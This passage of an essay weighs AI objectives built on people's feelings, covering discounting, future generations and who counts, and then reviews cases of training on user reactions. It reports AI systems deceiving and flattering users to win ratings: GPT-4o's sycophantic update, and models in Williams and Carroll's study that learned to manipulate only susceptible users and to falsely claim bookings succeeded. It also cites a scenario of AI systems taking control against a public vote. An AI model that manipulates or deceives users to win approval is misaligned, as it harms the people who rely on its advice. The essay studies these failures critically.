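| Joy that a cousin is among the newcomers | A real benefit, but no reason to give the cousin more water than a stranger |
| Anger that the newcomers belong to another ethnic group | Real distress, but no reason to keep them out |
| Fear that a sound dam will burst | A real harm, which the truth may remove |

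The joy and the anger are hard to fit into a single sum because they are part of someone's welfare but would also distort how the system treats other people. One solution is to count them only when choosing among plans that treat the newcomers equally well. The system could then pay for events where residents and newcomers meet, if these would make the residents less angry, but it couldn't reduce their anger by cancelling the newcomers' homes. This is more generous to angry people than Harsanyi's rule, which excludes their hostility entirely.

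A system could also exclude too much. Some people recycle because of their moral convictions and find it satisfying. Dworkin's strictest statements would leave out satisfaction that depends on such convictions. A planner who followed those statements would see the recycling only as wasted effort and might try to stop it. Chang suggests counting what people want for their own lives, whatever moral views lie behind it, and excluding only what they want to impose on others.

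A single feeling is often about both a person's own life and other people's. Dworkin's example in The New York Review of Books is a white student who prefers white classmates. The preference concerns the company he keeps, but it may depend on contempt for Black people, and Dworkin doubts that any practical test could separate the two.

Dworkin later described two ways to handle such mixtures. A society could ignore every feeling that might include contempt, but it would then also ignore people's legitimate wishes about their own surroundings. Or it could count mixed feelings but never let them justify serious damage to anyone. He chose the second option for restrictions on displaying pornography. In the valley, a resident's distress might combine grief for her mother with contempt for the newcomers. Under Dworkin's rule, that distress could delay the flooding by a month or move the shoreline,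 but it couldn't by itself keep 40,000 people out.

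## How much should living people's feelings weigh against future people's welfare?

A system planning the dam could ask the 40,000 newcomers how they feel about it, because they are alive, but not the people who will drink from the reservoir in 2150. An objective based on present reactions counts those future people only if somebody alive now cares about them.

An AI system that learns its objective from people pools the preferences of those who already exist. Eckersley warns in a footnote that this may build in a "person-affecting" ethics, which focuses on the interests of existing people. He adds that it could lead to a "dictatorship of the present", a phrase that has an exact meaning in economics.

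### Two kinds of dictatorship

Chichilnisky (1996), in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, considers an endless series of generations, each with a utility between 0 and 1. A plan is a sequence of these utilities, α = (α₁, α₂, α₃, …), and a welfare function W scores every sequence.

Chichilnisky's two axioms forbid dictatorships of the present and of the future. A rule W for ranking plans is a dictatorship of the present if, whenever it ranks one plan above another, there is some generation after which no change to people's utilities, in either plan or both, would alter the ranking. W is a dictatorship of the future if changing the utilities of any finite number of early generations would never affect the ranking.

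The usual method of cost-benefit analysis gives each generation less weight than the one before. This makes it a "dictatorship of the present", meaning that a large enough lead among earlier generations settles which plan ranks higher, whatever happens to later ones. Suppose each generation's welfare is scored from 0 to 1 and the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. All the generations after the tenth then have a combined weight of 1/1,024, so they cannot reverse a lead of 0.01 in weighted welfare over the first ten.

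Chichilnisky writes that at a discount rate of 5 percent a year, preventing the destruction of the earth 200 years from now would be worth no more than people would invest in an apartment. This exaggerates the effect. Since 1.05²⁰⁰ is about 17,300, losing a year's world output of $30 trillion then would count as a loss of about $1.7 billion today, which is far more than an apartment but still only about the price of a large sports stadium.

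Judging plans by their long-run average makes the opposite mistake, because a thousand generations of misery have no effect on the average of an endless sequence. Chichilnisky's solution is to add the two approaches together:

W(α) = Σ λ_g α_g + φ(α)

The sum gives each generation g a positive weight λ_g, and the weights shrink fast enough that their total is finite. The term φ(α) depends only on the distant future, for example on the level at which utility eventually settles.

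Suppose a plan called Spend gives the first three generations a welfare of 0.9 and everyone after them 0.1, while a plan called Save gives every generation 0.5. With weights that start at 1/2 and halve with each generation, the discounted sums are 0.8 for Spend and 0.5 for Save. The long-run levels are 0.1 for Spend and 0.5 for Save. If the discounted sum gets a share θ of the total weight and the long-run level gets the rest, Spend scores 0.1 + 0.7θ and Save scores 0.5, so Save scores higher when θ is below 4/7.

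Chichilnisky proved that every continuous function that satisfies both axioms has this form, provided that the rate at which it trades one generation's utility for another's doesn't depend on how well off they are. Without that condition, other functions can also satisfy both axioms. *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions* describes some that count the present generation's wellbeing only if the future is better off.

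An objective based entirely on people's present reactions doesn't have to be a dictatorship of the present in this sense. If people today are horrified by the thought of extinction in the year 5000, then what happens in 5000 affects the score.

The axioms require only that the present and the future each get some weight, and they don't specify how much. A function that counted the next million years and nothing afterwards would fail as a dictatorship of the present, but one that gave all the people now alive a combined billionth of the weight could pass.

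### A plan with 100 billion beneficiaries

Suppose a plan gives 100 billion future people 0.1 units of welfare each, but the thought of it makes all 8 billion living people feel bad, scored as −1 unit each. Let k be the weight on living people's feelings. An AI system could add up everyone's units, with living people's feelings multiplied by k, or it could average each group and combine the two averages using the same weight.

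| Weight k | Totals: 10 − 8k (billions) | Group averages: 0.1 − k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +9.6 | +0.05 |
| 1 | +2 | −0.9 |
| 1.5 | −2 | −1.4 |

The plan passes unless k is above 1.25 when we compare totals, but it fails once k is above 0.1 when we compare averages. A designer who chose k = 1 because it sounded neutral would have decided whether the plan passes by choosing between totals and averages, perhaps without noticing.

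Averaging each group separately makes such a difference because it gives the groups equal weight, regardless of their size. If the plan helped 10,000 billion future people, the threshold would rise to 125 using totals but stay at 0.1 using averages. A single average over all 108 billion people would not have this effect, since dividing the total by 108 billion can't change its sign.

*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) argues that combining people's views can't replace moral decisions about how to weigh things. It only moves those decisions, often to places where they are hard to see. The choice between totals and averages is an example.

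The result also depends on the units. Suppose the 0.1 is a gain for each year of an 80-year life, while the distress lasts one year. The future gain is then 800 billion units against a loss of 8 billion, so when totals are compared, the plan passes unless k is above 100.

If the feelings count only as welfare and the units are comparable, k should be 1. The plan in the table then passes on total welfare, by 10 to 8. Anyone who judges by totals and still wants to stop the plan has to argue that the distress is evidence of some further loss, that it is part of the standard for judging outcomes, or that living people deserve extra weight.

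### Reasons to favour the living

One reason to give living people's feelings extra weight is consent. People alive today can refuse a plan, and someone who will pay for it or lose her home to it can reasonably expect the planner to ask her. But consent is a decision, and it can differ from what a person feels. A resident might agree to a dam despite her grief, and a system that measured only the grief would wrongly record a refusal. Living people also cannot consent to a harm on behalf of those who will suffer it later.

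Another reason is political legitimacy. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) claims that many people who work on AI lean towards total utilitarianism, which most of the public rejects, and that letting this theory guide AI would be undemocratic. It warns about utilitarians who would risk human extinction for the chance of a universe full of blissful AIs. In one of its scenarios, the public votes to keep humans in charge, but utilitarians release AI systems that take control anyway.

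This is a good argument against overriding a vote, but it applies to every theory the public hasn't chosen, including Eigenism, the one the essay recommends. Under Eigenism, people should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. If connection halved with each generation, a descendant ten generations away would count for 1/1,024 as much as oneself. Weighting generations this way gives the discounted sum again, which is a dictatorship of the present.

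Person-affecting ethics provides a more basic reason. If the 100 billion people never exist, nobody misses out, whereas the 8 billion already exist and are distressed. On the strictest version of this view, the future gain counts for nothing, so the plan fails at any positive k.

Derek Parfit pointed out that large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two, almost everyone alive would be someone who wouldn't have existed under a different policy. A plan that left these people a poisoned valley would make none of them worse off than they would otherwise have been, as long as their lives were still worth living. Few people can accept that such a plan wrongs nobody. Living people's horror at the plan could be a reason to reject it even though it makes none of these future people worse off, but only if living people felt that horror.

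Longtermists, who think improving the far future is a moral priority, reply that when a person is born matters no more than where. Future people will probably greatly outnumber us, and they can't vote, protest or bargain. Living people already control every decision, so giving their feelings extra weight adds to their advantage.

Longtermists have to rely on forecasts, though. If the plan has a 50 percent chance of working, the threshold in totals falls from 1.25 to 0.625, and the plan no longer passes at k = 1. Uncertainty is a reason to discount a benefit, and it applies equally to benefits for people alive today.

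### Judging advanced AI by its effects on existing people

Giving priority to the living may sound cautious, but it can recommend enormous risks. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers when to launch an AI far more capable than humans, judging only by the interests of people who already exist. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it fails, with probability x, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy when

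(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success would extend the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 percent.

This model compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's more detailed models allow for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. In those models, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. This is because many people would die of ordinary causes during a long wait and miss their chance at the longer life.

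He leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work. Including them could reverse the result. Suppose that waiting 50 years would cut the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 5 percent, and that 10,000 billion people will live if humanity survives. The delay would then save an expected 500 billion future lives, over 60 times the number of people alive now.

Bostrom's model also counts how long existing people live but not how they feel about the gamble. At a 90 percent risk, launching gives each person an expected 140 years instead of 40. Many people would presumably still be appalled, because they want their children to live and humanity to continue. *full speed ahead*, by Haggstrom, discusses Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up AI. Haggstrom finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances, although at 58 he is one of the people whose life expectancy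 the model covers. An AI system that served existing people's welfare could therefore act against their feelings, even if the calculation left out future people.

### How patient should the objective be?

A designer might accept that the future matters and let living people decide how much weight to give it. Economists often do something similar when they discount public investments at the market interest rate, which reflects how people trade the present against the future in their own lives. Caplin and Leahy argue in *The Social Discount Rate* (2004) that this practice "rests on faith, not on logic", because it is justified only if people's preferences, including those about past choices, stay the same over time.

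Suppose that Nora, at 30, gives a pleasure she will have at 60 half the weight of one she can have now, so her choices show a ratio of 2 to 1. At 60, she may give the pleasures she had at 30 half the weight of present ones, because they are over. If a planner counts both views equally, pleasure at 30 has a weight of 1 + 0.5 and pleasure at 60 has a weight of 0.5 + 1, so the planner shouldn't discount at all. The 2 to 1 ratio would be right only if Nora still accepted it when looking back. Caplin and Leahy think the conditions for this are demanding, and that policymakers should generally be more patient than private citizens.

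Anticipation makes the imbalance worse for an objective based on present reactions, because a survey of today's feelings records people's hope and dread about a plan but not their later relief or regret. Future generations are also in a weaker position than Nora at 60, since she once made the decision herself and had some concern for her later self.

People are less short-sighted about the distant future than a fixed discount rate implies. *What Is Sustainable Development?* (Chichilnisky, 1997) reports tentative evidence that people discount at 15 percent a year or more over periods up to five years, about 10 percent over ten years, 5 percent over 30 to 50 years and 2 percent over a century. At these rates, a benefit 40 years away and one 100 years away both count for about a seventh of a benefit today. People seem to care less about distant benefits, but not to distinguish much between one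 distant date and another.

### When the public changes its mind

Under the regular revisions that Aliman and Kester propose, future people would become evaluators once they existed, and society could even change the final goal. But a project that takes longer than the interval between revisions could be abandoned at any revision before it is finished.

Suppose a sea wall takes eight years to build, costs 10 units a year and brings a benefit of 100 when it is finished. Storms destroy it if work stops. At each revision, the system subtracts the remaining cost from the benefit, adds the public's current reaction, and builds if the result is positive.

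| Year | Benefit minus remaining cost | Public reaction | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +20 | +5 | Start |
| 1 | +30 | −35 | Abandon |
| 3 | +20 | +5 | Start again |
| 4 | +30 | −35 | Abandon |

The town has spent 20 units and has no wall. It would have gained 20 units by finishing the wall and lost nothing by never starting. Each decision followed the public's feelings at the time, but the decisions together left the town worse off than either consistent policy would have.

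Averaging the last two reactions would help. In year 1 the average is −15, so the score is +15 and work continues. But the same rule would delay the system's response if residents had turned against the wall because engineers discovered that it would flood the next town. A system that expects the public to change its mind also has a reason to make the project irreversible before the next revision.

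People can approve a plan that their descendants then reject, even if attitudes never change. Suppose a clean-up costs 1 unit and brings 2.4 units ten years later. If people discount the benefit at 10 percent a year, it is worth only 0.93 today, so they decline. Now suppose they consider the same clean-up starting in 90 years, and discount both the cost and the benefit at 2 percent a year. The cost counts as 0.17 and the benefit as 0.33, so they approve. When the 90 years have passed, their descendants face an immediate cost and a benefit ten years away, so they discount the benefit at 10 percent a year and decline.

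Chichilnisky's criterion has a similar problem. Suppose every generation can live at 0.5, or one generation can accept 0 so that all later ones live at 0.9. If each generation gets half the weight of the one before, the sacrifice slightly lowers the discounted sum, and the reduction shrinks the later the sacrifice is made. But if no generation makes it, the long-run level, which the criterion also counts, stays at 0.5. Any plan that includes the sacrifice can therefore be improved by delaying it one generation, so no plan is best.

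*Resource conservation across generations in a Ramsey-Chichilnisky model* reports that the Chichilnisky criterion, which puts separate weight on the distant future, has no optimal solution in a standard model of economic growth. When the paper instead models the generations as players in a game, those who start with highly productive resources end up following the ordinary discounted plan, and the weight on the distant future has no effect. In *Equilibrium resource management with altruistic overlapping generations*, Ekeland, Karp and Sumaila (2014) find something similar for a fishery: as long as the current generation has some concern for people not yet born, the amount of concern doesn't change the policy. If this is true more widely, a designer who raises the weight on future people may achieve little unless one generation can bind the next.

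A designer could prevent reversals by permanently fixing today's feelings in an AI's objective, but future people may value different things. *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation* (Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal, 1998) examines this problem for resources that nobody can restore, such as the Amazon rainforest. Suppose people today value a forest at 2 and a mine in its place at 3. An AI with their feelings fixed in its objective would dig the mine. If the next generation is equally likely to value the forest at 10 or at 0, waiting would be better. They would keep the forest if they valued it at 10 and otherwise dig the mine, still worth 3, for an average of 6.5.

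A reasonable compromise would let each revision change whatever people can later undo, but require approval at several revisions before the system destroys anything irreplaceable. This would protect the forest, but it would be less useful for the sea wall, because the town could lose land while waiting for more approval.

### Who counts as an evaluator?

Seth Baum (2020) argues that society has no single ethical view for an AI system to follow. Its designers must decide in advance whose views to include (standing), how to identify those views (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). These decisions affect one another. Suppose researchers can reach only 5 billion of the 8 billion living people in the earlier example. The measured distress falls to 5 billion units, so the threshold in totals rises from 1.25 to 2. Adding up the distress treats the missing 3 billion people as if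 they felt nothing. If researchers average it instead, they assume the missing people feel the same as everyone else, which may be just as wrong for people in war zones or with severe dementia.

Of the people alive now, children will live with the results the longest, and about a quarter of the world's population is under 15. A 12-year-old can react to a plan for her town, but a baby can't. Parents could answer for their children, but they also have their own interests, such as lower taxes now. Treating a baby as having no reaction would give her the same standing as someone not yet born.

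Many animals have feelings but can't consider a plan. A hen can suffer in a cage without having a view on a proposal to build more cages. Her suffering can count as welfare, but an objective based on reactions to plans would include it only if people minded it. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, criticises Yudkowsky's well-known proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, on these grounds. Under this proposal, an AI system would do what humans would agree on if they knew more and had longer to think. Only existing humans would be consulted.

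The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested that animals' wellbeing is already part of what humans want. Moret answers by imagining a system that consulted only men, or only the chief executive of the company that built it. Those people might care about everyone else after enough reflection, but nobody would want to depend on that. He thinks animals can rely on human goodwill even less, given how people treat them on factory farms. The same reply applies to people not yet born. Most of us care about our grandchildren, but we know very little about anyone who will live in 2400, and they can't object to what we leave them.

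AI systems might one day need standing too. AI Frontiers reports early evidence that AI models behave as if they feel pleasure and pain, though nobody has shown that they actually feel either. If they do, their suffering could count as welfare, as a hen's could. Making them evaluators is riskier, because a company can copy software. If it ran 8 billion copies of a system that felt +1 about the plan, they would cancel out the distress of every living person.

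Baum warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people could also manipulate an AI system's values by changing who belongs to society, through fertility policy or even genocide. A list of evaluators fixed on the day the system starts, like Hibbard's, would remove the reward for making copies, but it would also leave out every child born afterwards.

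## What has happened when AI systems were trained on immediate reactions?

Several companies have built systems that learn from people's reactions, and the evaluators are the product's users. A social network can rank posts by the reactions they get, and a chatbot's developer can reward the answers that users like.

This evidence is only indirectly relevant to Aliman and Kester's proposal, because people who click an angry face or a thumbs-up are reacting to something they have already received, not to a simulated future. A user who likes a flattering answer doesn't yet know where the advice will lead, so her mistake doesn't show that a well-informed viewer would make a similar one.

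Past cases can show whether a reaction remains a reliable sign of quality once a system is rewarded for producing it. A thumbs-up may be a fairly good sign of a helpful answer as long as nobody is trying to collect thumbs-up. When training rewards whatever gets a thumbs-up, that sign may become less reliable, because an answer can get a thumbs-up without being helpful. An objective based on feelings carries the same risk, whether people are reacting to a chatbot's answer or to a film about the year 2100.

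### Five points for an angry face

In 2016 Facebook gave its users five new ways to respond to a post besides "like": "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) describe how engineers programmed the algorithm that ranks people's feeds to give each of these emoji five times the weight of a like. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step, so the post must have made a stronger emotional impression.

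Suppose 100 people like a post about a new park, and 30 people click the angry face under a post about immigration. At one point per like and five per angry face, the park post gets 100 points and the immigration post gets 150. The feed therefore favours the immigration post, which may then make more people angry and earn more points. Under these weights, strong feelings raised a post's score whether they were pleasant or not, whereas anger would have lowered the score in Aliman and Kester's film check.

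Subtracting points for anger would have caused a different problem. People often click the angry face because of what a post reports, and are still glad they read it. If a newspaper revealed that a company had poisoned a river, its report would lose points for every reader it angered, and the feed would rank it low.

According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, Facebook's own researchers found in 2018 that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, toxic political content and poor-quality news. Surveys also showed that users disliked seeing the angry face on their own posts. Integrity staff warned that the platform was amplifying anger, but managers didn't always act on the warnings. Facebook lowered the weight it gave to angry reactions in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. The cuts reduced the spread of harmful posts, and the company's data scientists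 found that people used Facebook as much as before, so the extra weight had apparently brought no commercial benefit.

The Cato Institute defends the original weights, pointing out that users chose "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so emoji reactions did far more to promote posts that people loved. This is right about Facebook as a whole, but the angry reaction dominated many pages, as Nieman Lab notes, and Fox News drew nearly twice as many angry reactions as anyone else. A publisher deciding what to post next would look at the reactions on its own page.

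### What people respond to and what they want

Facebook's researchers studied one signal among many, but in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues (2023) compared a whole ranking system with what its users said they wanted. They recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the top tweets from each person's personalised timeline, which Twitter ranked largely by how likely the person was to like, reply to or otherwise engage with each tweet. For comparison, they also collected the most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then described how the tweets made them feel and whether they wanted to see them.

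Among political tweets, 62 percent of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52 percent of the most recent ones. Hostility to the other political side appeared in 46 percent, compared with 38 percent. Participants said the political tweets the algorithm chose made them feel worse about their opponents, and they didn't prefer those tweets to the most recent ones.

This study is stronger evidence against using engagement as an objective than against using feelings. Replying to a tweet isn't a feeling, and participants' reports of how they felt revealed a problem that didn't show up in the engagement data. An algorithm that used those reports as evidence might have done better.

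Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by whether participants said they wanted to see them. This ranking contained less anger and hostility, but it may also have strengthened echo chambers, since people are less keen to see tweets from the other political side. It gave people what they asked for, but someone who thinks citizens should hear their opponents' arguments wouldn't be satisfied with it either.

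### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

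Developers train a chatbot with several reward signals at once. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company said, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that its changes weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

An example with invented scores shows how adding a useful signal can do this. A man asks whether he should put his savings into a café, and three possible answers get the following scores.

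| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Slightly flattering | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Very flattering | 0.40 | 0.90 |

If the thumbs signal has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the candid answer scores 0.8 − 0.3w, the slightly flattering one 0.75 − 0.05w, and the very flattering one 0.4 + 0.5w. The candid answer scores highest when w is below 0.2, the slightly flattering one when w is between 0.2 and about 0.64, and the very flattering one above that. When w is between 0.2 and 1, the main signal still counts towards the total and is still highest for the candid answer, but a flattering answer has the higher total.

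OpenAI had chances to notice the problem before the release. Its automated evaluations didn't detect it, and the company had asked human testers to focus on tone and style without mentioning sycophancy. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off". But users rated the new version well in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups, and OpenAI released it.

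Those tests were a poor check because they relied on much the same kind of reaction as the new reward, so a model that had learned to please people in the moment was likely to do well on them. Aliman and Kester's feedback loop could have the same problem, although measuring satisfaction over time, as they propose, would help. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

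After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would change its training methods and standing instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy. It also promised more safeguards for honesty in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025), the company concluded that it should test for behaviour problems as seriously as for other safety risks. It did not dismiss users' ratings, since a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong. The update also combined several changes, so the episode can't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings alone.

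### Learning whom to manipulate

GPT-4o flattered people so openly that they noticed within days, but training on feedback can also produce behaviour that most users never see. Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to maximise the ratings of simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and help with bookings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. For example, a model could earn a good rating by claiming that a failed booking had succeeded.

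Williams and Carroll then made only 2 percent of the simulated users susceptible to manipulation. The models learned to recognise those users and manipulate them, while behaving properly with everyone else. A hypothetical example shows why training would favour this. If honest answers got a 6 out of 10 from every user, while manipulative answers got a 9 from susceptible users and a 2 from the others, a model would get the highest ratings by manipulating only the susceptible users.

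| How the model behaves | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 6.00 |
| Manipulates everyone | 2.14 |
| Manipulates only the susceptible 2 percent | 6.06 |

Manipulating only the susceptible users works slightly better than honesty, although manipulating everyone would work badly. This raises the average by only 0.06, so a developer watching the average would see nothing unusual. A developer who read 50 random conversations would find about one with a susceptible user.

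Williams and Carroll tried two repairs. They continued ordinary safety training alongside the training on feedback, and they used other language models to filter out bad answers. Both helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by teaching the model to manipulate people more subtly.

The users in these experiments were language models, and the researchers had deliberately made some of them gullible, so the results can't show how often a deployed chatbot does this to real people. They do show that a system can discover the behaviour without anyone suggesting it, as the theory of influenceable rewards predicts. A system could use the same strategy to raise a sum of the whole public's feelings, by influencing the few people whose feelings are easiest to change.

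### Flattery and the person outside the conversation

A user's rating also leaves out anyone who isn't in the conversation. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) studied what happens when people ask a chatbot about a conflict with somebody else. Some participants got answers from a sycophantic model and others from a model more willing to disagree. In one experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives.

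Participants rated the sycophantic model's answers as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. They were also significantly less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. Cheng and colleagues looked for a reason and found that the sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. The researchers measured what participants said they were willing to do and didn't track what they did afterward.

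Suppose a man quarrels with his sister about who should look after their father. A chatbot assures him that he is right, so he gives it a good rating and doesn't call her. A system trained on his rating has no information about how she feels. Aliman and Kester's proposal is better in this respect than the methods companies have used, because an objective that counted everyone's feelings would include hers. But it would have to use her hypothetical reaction, since she has never seen the conversation.

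Real conversations show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analyses 1.5 million conversations with the company's model, Claude, to see how often it might undermine people's judgement about what to believe, value or do. Severe cases were rare, but users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with this potential. When users seemed to have acted on Claude's judgement instead of their own, ratings were lower than usual, which suggests regret. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

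Sycophancy seems to be a particular problem in conversations about relationships. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes another Anthropic study from 2026, which found sycophantic behaviour in 25 percent of these conversations and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Users can rarely check an answer on either subject.

### Rating advice after seeing what it leads to

If people regret some of their ratings, a developer could ask for the ratings later, but waiting months for each one would make training very slow and expose people to bad advice in the meantime. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes simulating the consequences instead. The method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, is a variation on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which evaluators compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more common.

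An evaluator who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself affects her guess. Let s be the true state of the world, U(s) how well things go for the user, and z the user's state of mind after the conversation. An immediate rating reflects

E[U(s)], with s drawn from b(s | z)

where b is what the user now believes. The chatbot can change z by what it tells her, so it can raise the rating without improving anything. A hindsight rating replaces b with a separate model of the world that doesn't take the conversation as evidence.

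For example, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying a suitable one is worth +1 to her and buying an unsuitable one is worth −1. A certain television has only a 10 percent chance of having 8K, but a chatbot convinces her that the chance is 90 percent. She therefore believes that her expected utility from buying it is 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, when it is actually 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Training on her immediate rating bases the chatbot's reward on the +0.8, while training on a rating in hindsight bases it on the −0.8.

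Liang and colleagues trained small language models as shopping assistants, restaurant guides and course advisers. In the shopping task, a simulated customer asked about three products, chose one or none, and rated the service. In the hindsight condition, the customer learned whether the purchase met their requirement before rating the service. The researchers scored the real result separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $2,500 when the cheapest suitable television cost $2,000 would score 0.8.

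When a model was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while real utility fell below zero. In one exchange, that model told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. A model trained with hindsight correctly said that none of the options had it.

The researchers then tested the finished models with 200 people, 100 per model. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after making their choice. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

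| | Model trained on immediate ratings | Model trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have had no reason to prefer the second model. But people who used the first model did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with real utility for the second model, which was honest, but not for the first, which had learned in training to please people.

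Hindsight training on shopping alone also improved the model's performance on other tests. Its average score on questions designed to reveal made-up answers rose from 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate feedback. Its sycophancy rate changed much less, falling from 68.5 to 66.7 percent.

Of the experiments with trained models, this one comes closest to testing Aliman and Kester's idea that people should experience a simulated result before they judge it, and its results support that idea. However, the simulation helped because evaluators learned from it whether the television had 8K resolution, which required neither virtual reality nor a record of their valence. The ratings were also stated judgements of satisfaction, and during training a language model supplied them in place of people.

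Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation in RLHS may not capture long chains of cause and effect. This limit would matter more for the dam than for a television. They argue that even an inaccurate model of the world gives the chatbot no incentive to mislead people, because what it tells them can't change the simulated result. But the chatbot would still learn from the inaccuracies. If the simulation wrongly assumed that cheap televisions never break, training would favour recommending them.

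The method also treats the user's preferences as fixed, so although it protects her from a chatbot that changes her beliefs about a product, it doesn't protect her from one that changes what she wants. Once a chatbot had turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, he would give it a good rating in hindsight. A designer might therefore combine RLHS with Hibbard's repair by asking a model of the original person to judge the simulated consequences.

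### Rewarding a simulated user's mood

Liang and colleagues moved away from momentary satisfaction, whereas researchers at the Chinese company Tencent used a momentary feeling as the whole reward. In *RLVER* (reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards), Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) wanted to train models to comfort people.

The feelings belong to a simulated user, which is another language model playing a part. The researchers give it a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply, it works out how the reply would make such a person feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes its next message in that mood. A conversation lasts at most ten turns. If e_T is the emotion score at the end, the reward is

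r = e_T / 100

so a user who finishes at 80 earns the model 0.8.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 500 scenarios such as academic stress and quarrels with friends. They compared two common training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, with and without a requirement that the model write out its reasoning before replying. The first column below shows the average final emotion score in emotional support conversations. The second shows the score in everyday chat, which wasn't part of the training.

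| Model | Emotional support | Everyday chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 37.8 |
| PPO, no written reasoning | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| PPO, written reasoning | 79.2 | 62.1 |
| GRPO, no written reasoning | 68.3 | 49.2 |
| GRPO, written reasoning | 72.0 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 83.3 |

The best version nearly matched GPT-4o at emotional support and largely kept its ability in mathematics and programming. Training cut the share of its support conversations that ended with an emotion score below 10 from 76 percent to 9 percent. Models that didn't write out their reasoning tended to give safe, generic replies, such as telling people they weren't alone. The best version remained well behind GPT-4o in everyday chat, so it had learned a narrower skill than getting on with people in general.

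Wang and colleagues call the scores "verifiable" because the simulator derives each one through explicit steps from the simulated user's personality, goals and conversation so far. They hope this will prevent the model from exploiting quirks in a learned reward. But an explicit procedure can still be wrong about people. By default, DeepSeek-V3 played the simulated user in both training and testing, so a high score mainly shows that the trained model is good at pleasing DeepSeek-V3's imitation of a person. That imitation has some connection with reality, because the scores correlate strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships and with ratings of empathy.

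Unless the simulator has feelings, nobody feels anything when the emotion score goes up, so the scores can't count as anyone's welfare. They can only be evidence of how a real person would feel. Such scores predict feelings in conversation much as the video models described earlier predict viewers' feelings, except that here another model is being trained to raise the scores.

The reward also ignores how the user felt during the conversation, which Kahneman and his co-authors would have included in total utility, and everything that happens to the user afterwards. If a user who wants to resign in anger ends the conversation with a score of 90 because the model encouraged him, the reward is 0.9. If the model persuades him to wait until morning and he ends with a score of 60, the reward is 0.6, even if he would thank the model the next day. The hidden intention offers some protection, because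 a simulated user who secretly wants honest advice could lose patience with flattery, but it protects only users who want honesty at the time.

When a user wants comfort, their feelings in the moment may be close to the right thing to measure. A grieving woman who talks to a chatbot may just want to feel a little better. But measuring momentary feelings becomes a problem when someone uses the same model to make a decision. A developer could address this by simulating the user a month later, as RLHS does with purchases, and rewarding the model for how that later user feels about the conversation.

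### What developers now ask of their models

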